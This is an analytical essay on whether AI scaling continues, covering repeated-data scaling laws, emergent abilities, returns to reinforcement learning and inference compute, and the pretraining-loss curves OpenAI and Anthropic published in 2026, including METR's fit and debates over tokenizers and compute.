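Chinchilla's formula assumes that the model is never trained on the same text twice. At the best balance between model size and data, each tenfold increase in compute requires about 3.1 times as many tokens, which means roughly 16 trillion tokens at 10²⁶ operations and 50 trillion at 10²⁷. Qwen3, for comparison, used 36 trillion. Bell recounts in *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that pretraining as we know it would end because there is only one internet.

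The simplest remedy for a shortage of training text is to train on the same text more than once. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the standard result, from 2023, is that the first four passes are nearly as good as new text, useful gains continue until about 16 passes, and gains end at around 40. The formula behind that result counts repeated text as a smaller amount of new text, so it can predict that an extra pass is useless but never that it is harmful.

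In practice, extra passes over the same text can make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). They found that heavy repetition raised the loss, especially for large models trained on little text. These models overfit, meaning they learn their training text so closely that they predict other text less well. The simplest version of the paper's formula accounts for this by adding a fourth term to Chinchilla's, P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens.

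Researchers compared the Chinchilla formula with a new formula for dividing compute between model size and passes over the training text, and trained the models that each recommended. With 500 million unique tokens, they doubled the compute from 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Chinchilla formula then recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the result got worse, with loss rising by 0.08 nats. The new formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and loss fell by 0.04 nats. Whether the extra compute helped therefore depended on how the researchers divided it between model size and passes.

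*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated text by working out how much new text would have given the same improvement. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, which is five or six passes when D/N, the number of tokens per parameter, is 20. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving on gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

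Their results also imply a point beyond which more compute stops helping. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Within the range they studied, any run with more compute has a higher loss. However, the limit depends on the training recipe. Lovelace's models were still improving at nearly eight times that compute with the same amount of text.

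Chai and Xiong's limit also rises quickly with the amount of text. Doubling the text to a billion tokens raises it about fourfold, to 10¹⁹ operations. If the limit kept growing with the square of the text, it would be about 10²⁸ operations for a collection as large as Qwen3's, more than 20 times the total for Grok 4. This extrapolates very far from models with fewer than 400 million parameters, so I would not put much weight on the exact number. Still, it suggests that a shortage of text may not yet have stopped pretraining from scaling.

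Better methods can push the limit back further. Weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training, discourages overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual level cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* that the best level was 30 times the usual one. With that change, larger models kept improving along a power law even though the text stayed fixed, whereas models trained with the usual recipes had overfitted. An apparent shortage of data can therefore be partly due to methods that use the data poorly.

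Data quality also complicates the count, because developers may prefer repeating good text to adding bad text. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for both quality and repetition, and predicted loss for unseen data mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%.

Developers can also have a model write new text or paraphrase text they already have, but there is less evidence on how far such synthetic data can replace fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on paraphrases with models trained on repeated text. At the same loss, both sets of models did equally well on other tasks, so the paraphrases did no harm that the loss failed to capture. But the models were small, and the paper's scaling law, fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, had a typical error of about 8% on models of up to 600 million. That error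 is larger than the 5% to 7% drop in loss from ten times more compute in the worked example, so such a forecast would not be much use for planning a large run.

### From lower loss to new abilities

Scaling could also fail if loss kept falling but models stopped getting better at anything useful, and for a while the link between loss and ability looked erratic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance but models above some size suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities emergent and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them.

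Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method caused most of the sudden jumps in larger models' performance. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If each token has an independent 50% chance of being right, the model gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. That rises to 11% at 80% per token, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A score that gives partial credit would show the steady improvement.

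Delphi's results fit this explanation. Below about 10²¹ operations, its models' scores stay near chance, but the probabilities they assign to correct answers rise smoothly. The team therefore forecasts scores in two steps. It first uses compute to predict the probability a model will assign to correct answers, then converts this into a score using results from other models. It has made such forecasts for MMLU and for tests of coding and school mathematics.

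The jumps still matter under Schaeffer's argument. Someone who needs a correct ten-token answer gets nothing from a model that is right about eight tokens, so the sudden improvement is real for that person. Scoring also doesn't seem to explain every jump. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that the scaling curves for many tasks have bends that an ordinary power law cannot fit. These include some tasks that models train on directly, such as arithmetic with numbers of a given length. The paper joins several power laws into one curve, which fits the bends better, but small runs from before a bend may contain little information about where it will occur.

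Lower loss usually means better task results, but the size of the improvement varies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* concludes that loss is enough to predict a model's performance on other tasks. Lovelace's test runs include small exceptions. In one comparison at equal compute, the 2023 formula for repeated data produced a model with a loss 0.055 nats lower than the Chinchilla choice, yet it did slightly worse on a set of 19 language tasks. Chinchilla's loss was lower than Gopher's by half that amount, and it scored much higher on MMLU.

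These forecasts also apply only to models fresh from pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

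## Scaling experiments in reinforcement learning and reasoning at use

Since 2024, developers have had two further ways to turn compute into better answers. They can train a model with more reinforcement learning before release, or let it use more inference compute on each question. With extra inference compute, a model can reason for longer, make many attempts from which a program or another model picks the best, or run as a team of agents, which are copies of the model that work in parallel and share results.

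### What a straight line means

To measure the returns to RL, researchers test a model at intervals during training and plot its score against the RL compute used so far. To measure the returns to inference compute, they take a finished model and plot its score against the number of tokens or attempts it uses per question. Compute usually goes on a logarithmic axis, where every step of the same length is a tenfold increase. The points often lie close to a straight line:

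score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. OpenAI published two such charts for o1, its first reasoning model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reads from them that 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. If a score of 20% takes one unit of compute per question, 50% takes 10 units and 80% takes 100, so the first 30-point gain requires 9 additional units and the second requires 90.

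A percentage score can't go above 100%, so every such line must eventually bend.

### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

The largest public study of that bend comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. They set 1,000 of the problems aside and had the model attempt each of these 16 times after every 100 training steps. This formula fitted the results:

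R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that are correct after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In one comparison, the team's best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. At that value, the model has made 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase in compute adds less than 1% of the total gain. Someone who saw only the middle of the curve could mistake it for a straight line and expect the gains to continue.

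In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the model stayed close to the predicted curve up to 100,000. But the forecast covered only a doubling of compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

Different recipes had different ceilings. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and likewise found that larger models learned more from the same RL compute, although learning efficiency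 showed signs of levelling off as models grew.

A flat curve therefore shows that one recipe has stopped improving one model. Developers can often make further gains with a better method or a stronger base model, but an analyst should not credit those gains to added RL compute.

How the RL budget is divided seems to matter less. Khatri and colleagues got nearly the same curve with 8 to 32 attempts per problem, as long as total attempts per training step stayed the same. But *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off.

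### Later tests of the curve

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model once on maths problems alone and once on maths and coding problems. Both formulas fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly and were hard to tell apart. The team then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The maths model kept closer to the straight line, while the maths-and-coding model flattened out as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests but weaker for coding and planning.

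A straight-line trend early in RL training is poor evidence of how long the gains will last, even on the same base model.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extrapolated much further in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, but they studied two video games instead of language models. They gave each trained agent an Elo rating, as in chess, by comparing agents' results on the same game levels. Ten times more compute raised the rating by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, the agent with more compute would win on about four levels in five. The ratings followed a straight line over a hundredfold increase in compute, while the average game score did not extrapolate well. Ratings have no upper limit, so they can keep rising at the same rate. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every RL task has a scaling law, because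 in one of the games the best model size did not always grow with compute.

### How much RL a model can use

The returns to RL also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) using chess, where it was practical to vary both. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The team saw the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

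For a 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. It is unclear whether the share would keep rising at larger budgets. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls, and that pretraining takes the largest share when all stages compete for compute.

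If these results carry over to large models, developers will get diminishing returns from adding RL alone and will do better if they also improve the base model. No single figure for the returns to RL would then hold for all models.

### More compute per question

If a model has an independent chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy if a program can check it and hard otherwise.

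Average success rates can mislead. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng's base model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved only 34% of the problems, though it would have solved nearly all of them if they had been equally hard. Its chance of success on most problems was close to zero, and more attempts hardly helped. After RL on maths problems, the model solved 9.9% of the BoxNet problems on a single attempt and 51% with 1,024, so RL had made more of them solvable in practice.

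On most maths tests, RL raised the score for single attempts, but the model then solved fewer problems with 1,024 attempts than it had before RL. Shen and colleagues also found that RL raised single-attempt scores but did little to improve scores with 16 attempts, except in their smallest model. Part of the benefit of RL is therefore that the model needs less inference compute, since it finds on its first try answers it could already have found after many.

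A developer can also choose between a small model that uses more compute per answer and a larger model. Ord cites two estimates, one of them from Epoch AI, that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. Suppose the small model is the one in the earlier table, with 29 billion parameters and 10²³ operations of training. By the same scaling law, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have about 310 billion parameters. If the larger model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, it uses about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. To match it, the small model would need 1,000 times its usual compute, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. The larger model's savings would offset its extra training compute after about 170 million questions. On this rough estimate, long reasoning by a small model makes sense for a few hard problems, but a service with millions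 of users would use less compute overall with the larger model.

The exchange has limits. Ord notes that some models' scores level off below 80% however long they reason. Newer models may also need much less reasoning to reach the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. This comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of better training, because both probably changed.

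Evidence on teams of agents is thinner. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that several agents working in parallel beat one agent that thinks for longer, with a similar wait for the user. But ten agents working for a minute use roughly ten times as much compute as one agent working for the same time, so the result shows that teams save time, but not whether they get more out of each unit of compute.

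### Ord's case against scaling RL

Ord argues that RL gives much worse returns than either pretraining or inference compute. OpenAI's second o1 chart showed that 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. That is about half the slope for inference compute, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000 times more.

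The figure is rounded up slightly. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times more compute. Ord reads a later chart, which includes o1's successor o3, as showing the score rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies about 7,400 times more compute for the same 60-point gain.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. By the estimates above, one full GPT generation, or 100 times more pretraining compute, is worth about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take a million times more:

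100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL

One possible reason is that RL gives a model little to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

Epoch AI replied that the evidence is too weak to support the 10,000× figure, because the o1 charts had few points and OpenAI had removed the compute numbers from them. Methods have probably also improved since then. In Khatri's experiments, the slope for ScaleRL was more than twice that for GRPO, a widely used older method. If the RL slope in Ord's comparison doubled, the 10,000× would shrink to 100×. However, Khatri's experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs, and the reply depends on better software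 raising the returns to compute.

A more basic problem is that the exchange rate can't hold everywhere. If it did, a model with 10,000 times less RL could always catch up by thinking 100 times longer. Ord himself finds that RL let models make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer than before. Epoch AI reports that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. It agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already do, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL. The 10,000× figure is best read as a rough estimate for such tasks.

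### Why RL could grow so fast only once

Scaling up RL was worthwhile at first, despite poor returns, because developers had used so little compute on it that multiplying the amount added little to the total. Ord's example starts with RL at 1% of pretraining compute. The table extends this example, with pretraining fixed at 1 unit.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total from the last tenfold step |
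|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

If reinforcement learning (RL) starts at about 1% of the compute used for pretraining, the first two tenfold increases in RL compute together only double total training compute. The next multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggests that xAI's RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute by July 2025.

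Once RL is the larger part of training, RL compute can't keep growing faster than the company's total compute. Compute spending is growing about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, according to You. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, as Epoch AI estimates for chips, their compute grows about 4.5× to 6× a year. By one estimate, RL compute had been growing tenfold every four months, or 1,000× a year. That is three tenfold increases a year, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 at the slower rate. If each tenfold increase kept raising scores by the same amount, growth in RL compute would add only about a quarter as much to scores each year as before.

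Companies can delay the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. Given how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, moving all of its experimental compute would allow about one more tenfold increase in the compute for final runs, but it would also end the experiments that improve training methods.

I think this objection is stronger than Ord's exchange rate, because it needs only arithmetic and a rough idea of how large RL has become. But it predicts only a slowdown. Growth of 5× a year is still fast and would match the long-run trend in training compute.

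### What companies disclosed in 2026

Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is the clearest case of RL overtaking pretraining in compute. According to Digital Applied (2026), Cursor used 20 times more RL than for the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and used more compute after pretraining than in pretraining itself. Suppose pretraining used 1 unit of compute, and the later training was nearly all RL and used just over 1 unit. RL for the previous version would then have used about 0.05 units, so the 20-fold increase raised the total from about 1.05 units to 2. Another 20-fold increase would raise the total to about 21 units, more than ten times as much, so Cursor can no longer scale RL at this rate without greatly increasing its total compute.

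Two larger companies report that RL still gives steady gains. Meta says that Muse Spark's scores on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, with both one attempt and 16, and that accuracy also rose smoothly on problems outside the training set. The rise with 16 attempts is encouraging, given how little Shen's larger models improved on that measure. In its report on *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI describes "long, log-linear performance improvement" from its RL recipe. Both results are good evidence that large RL runs can be stable, but neither rules out gains slowing with further training. Meta's chart also shows training steps, which readers can't convert into compute.

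SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o. If so, their gains over GPT-4o show how much the early growth in computing power for reinforcement learning and reasoning at use improved the models.

Anthropic's recent figure is harder to interpret. Its chief science officer says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025. If the figure includes RL, most of these models improved without an enormous RL run, so the gains must have come largely from better methods and data, or from more inference compute. But "most" may leave out the largest models, which are the ones that matter for the frontier.

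### What would show that these routes still pay

The best evidence on RL would be a curve from a single large run, with compute figures on its axis, that continues well past the point where RL has used as much compute as pretraining. The company doing the run should keep the recipe fixed, forecast the second half of the curve from the first, and test the model on several kinds of task from outside the training set. It should also report scores at a fixed number of tokens per answer, because otherwise gains from longer reasoning will look like gains from RL.

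At the o1 chart's rate of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, compute growth of 4.5× to 6× a year would add roughly 11 to 13 points a year on a test as hard for the model as AIME was for o1. A much smaller gain, on a test where the model still had plenty of room to improve, would mean the returns to RL had fallen.

For inference compute, the useful chart plots one fixed model's score against all the compute it uses, including failed attempts, every agent in a team and the selection of the final answer. It should cover problems the model can't solve with little compute, and show how a larger model scores with the same compute. A series of released models can't replace either test, because each release may change the base model, the RL recipe and the length of reasoning at the same time.

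## Pretraining losses published by companies

Companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their frontier models. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did, within two weeks of each other. Loss had fallen at both companies, and at OpenAI it fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. But both companies plotted loss against dates instead of compute, so the plots don't show what caused the fall.

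### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for the company's base models (models fresh from pretraining) since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He proposes loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a measure that companies could compare and use in shared safety standards.

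OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code. Private code makes a good test because it isn't on the internet and OpenAI deliberately keeps it out of the training data, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

The losses below come from two Chinese-language reports, 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

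| Model | Date | Loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning. Between those two models, only GPT-4.5, which was much larger, had a clearly lower loss. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and returned to about GPT-4.5's level with GPT-5.5. More than three quarters of the fall from GPT-5.2 to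 Astra came after GPT-5.5.

According to 杨, Pachocki links a loss of 0.99 to fluent conversation and 0.91 to useful step-by-step reasoning. He links losses below 0.8 to transformative abilities in cybersecurity and higher mathematics, and a loss of about 0.76 to the first solutions of long-standing open problems. Du and colleagues (2024) provide some independent support for thresholds, finding that on certain tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular value, whatever their size. But Pachocki matched losses to abilities after the fact, and o3 could do far more than GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

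### METR's two-line fit

Two days later METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted a pair of connected straight lines to the curve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. With t in years and the break at τ, the fit has this form:

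L(t) = a − 0.022t before τ

L(t) = L(τ) − 0.156(t − τ) after τ

Its four adjustable numbers are the starting level a, the two slopes and the break date. The usual procedure is to try many break dates, fit the lines by least squares for each, and keep the date with the smallest total squared error.

OpenAI published losses for only 13 models. At least seven came before the break, so the steep line is based on at most six. Adding a second line can also let the fit follow the last few points. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, which discusses a different METR chart, points out that the extra line can always be used to match the final point exactly.

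A simple check supports the steep line here. GPT-5.2 had a loss of roughly 0.91 in December 2025, and Astra reached 0.761 eleven months later, a fall of about 0.16 a year. METR also left the unreleased model out of the fit, and including it would have made the line steeper.

The shallow line is less informative because its slope of 0.022 a year averages a drop and a plateau. OpenAI's loss never fell steadily at that rate. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. Without GPT-3.5, the early slope would be closer to zero and the ratio between the slopes much larger. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's own range for that ratio as four to ten, depending on the fit. The 2026 rate of about 0.16 a year is therefore a better number to remember than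 the "seven times".

### How much compute the fall would take

OpenAI may simply have started to scale up pretraining again. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company had failed to do so for two years. According to this account, OpenAI had spare chips once it fixed its pretraining problems and could do several larger training runs in quick succession. Chip records are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the loss of most of its new models hardly changed.

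Outsiders have estimated the compute used to train GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which allows a rough test of whether compute explains Astra's lower loss. GPT-4.5 took about nine times as much compute as GPT-4 and had a loss 0.034 lower, a drop of 0.036 per tenfold increase. Astra's loss is 0.115 lower than GPT-4.5's. At the same rate, that would take 3.2 tenfold increases, or about 1,700 times GPT-4.5's compute. All the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025 would have needed about two years for such a run. If that rate is right, compute can't explain most of Astra's improvement.

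The rate could be badly wrong, though, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens cover more text each, they are harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. GPT-4's loss would then have been higher on the new scale, and GPT-4.5's gain larger than it looks. The answer is very sensitive to this:

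| Extra code covered by each new token | GPT-4's loss on the new scale | Compute needed to reach Astra's loss, relative to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.910 | 1,700× |
| 5% | 0.956 | 24× |
| 10% | 1.001 | 8× |

Hoffmann's scaling law gives results similar to the lower two rows, depending on the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code, which is unknown. If that floor is 0.5, getting from GPT-4.5's loss to Astra's takes about 8 times the compute. If it is 0.6, it takes about 21 times. Eight times GPT-4.5's compute is roughly 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, which half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done in about two months.

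So a delayed jump in compute could explain most of the fall if the tokenizer hid part of GPT-4.5's gain or if GPT-4.5 was a weak run for its size. Otherwise, OpenAI must have found much better methods or data. Outsiders could estimate the tokenizer's effect by running both tokenizers, which are public, on similar code, but only OpenAI knows whether it has already corrected for that effect.

### Possible faults in the measurement

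The tokenizer change may also have hidden some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerating the acceleration. A tokenizer change can't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again after GPT-5.2, to a tokenizer whose tokens cover about 16% less code. OpenAI could settle this by publishing loss per character, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

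The test sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this. Every model was tested on the same text, so an odd passage would affect all of them, and the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are within 0.002 of each other. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 0.15. But a small sample may still be unrepresentative, in which case the curve would be accurate only for a narrow range of text.

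The training data may also have come to resemble the test, which is harder to rule out. OpenAI can keep its own files out of training and still train on similar code. It may have raised the share of code in its training data, which Raschka (2026) mentions as a typical part of pretraining work in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. AI tools also write a growing share of all code, so public code and OpenAI's code may have become more alike. In either case, loss on this sample would fall faster than loss on other kinds of text. Testing the same models on several kinds of text, including some written after their training ended, would address this problem.

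### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its losses on 4 December, in a reply by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it.

Anthropic's figures are about a third of OpenAI's. That is no sign that Claude predicts text better, because the companies used different test sets. As 机器之心 lists them, the losses were:

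| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

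Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. It fell by another 0.013 between Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5.2 in the autumn, a similar pace, so the released models in this list show no sharp break during 2026. Loss fell faster for the internal models, by 0.013 in three months, but there are only three of them. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's loss had no long plateau beforehand.

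Plotting losses against release dates also has a weakness, because companies can have models well before they release them. By August, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it released later. If a company shortened the delay between training and release, its progress would seem to speed up even if its research had not.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that these include models that advanced the frontier and that many took far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven so much of the growth in capability that a model's training compute is now a far worse guide to its ability than its loss. He thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

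This is the most direct statement from a leading company that software has mattered more than the size of training runs, but it isn't proof. Anthropic has not given compute figures for each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much the runs grew as the loss fell. Kaplan also still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it.

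### Stored-up ideas or faster research

If OpenAI's methods did improve, the improvements may have accumulated gradually but reached its models all at once. gw cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. That date is very close to METR's break. gw estimates that about five or six months passed between Spud and the next big pretraining run, and outsiders usually estimate that such a run takes three to four months. This left OpenAI time to combine ordinary research it had already done with a larger run.

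gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It deserves that status, since it needs no change in the speed of research. It also makes a prediction. A stock of old ideas runs out, and so does a stock of idle chips, so OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly. The unreleased model is 0.029 below Astra, which suggests that the fall had not stopped by November. By Hoffmann's formula, a gain of that size takes only about two to three times more compute if the floor is between 0.5 and 0.6, so one more model of unknown size can't decide the matter. A year or so of further releases probably could.

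The alternative is that software progress has sped up, perhaps because AI now does some of the research. Pachocki says AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

The timing is evidence against AI assistance as the cause of the break in February. A model released then was pretrained months earlier, using methods that researchers had tested before that. Any AI that helped with those methods dated from 2025, when agents were much weaker and before the burst Pachocki expected. AI help is more plausible for the models of late 2026. Anthropic's curve is also evidence against AI assistance as the cause of the February break. Anthropic's staff use AI heavily too, so an acceleration caused by AI research tools should appear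 at both companies. So far it is clear only at OpenAI, which favours a cause specific to that company.

### Plotting loss against compute

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI included a chart like that in its 2023 report on GPT-4. It plotted loss on OpenAI's own code against training compute, expressed relative to GPT-4's, and GPT-4's loss matched the prediction from smaller runs.

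OpenAI could largely separate the effect of added compute from that of more efficient methods by training a series of small models with its 2023 methods and drawing a scaling curve through them and GPT-4. If Astra lay on the extended curve, added compute would explain its lower loss. If it lay well below, the horizontal distance from Astra to the curve would show how much less compute the newer methods need to reach the same loss.

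A second series with current methods would show whether that gain is the same at every scale or grows with compute, as it does with the Transformer.

A small model trained on well over 20 training tokens per parameter, to make it cheap to serve, has a higher loss than the best possible for its compute, so its point would lie above the curve even if the training methods were good. GPT-4o may be an example, and part of OpenAI's plateau may reflect a preference for cheap models. OpenAI would therefore have to publish parameters and training tokens too, or mark which runs aimed for the lowest loss. It should also count the compute used to produce synthetic data.

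Even a perfect chart of this kind could show that methods improved tenfold, but not whether people or AI systems found the improvements, or when they found them. To show this, OpenAI would have to date the main improvements and measure each separately at a fixed amount of compute.

### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of progress that doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Their losses were almost the same, at 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis says that both models had the same base, which would explain the similar losses.

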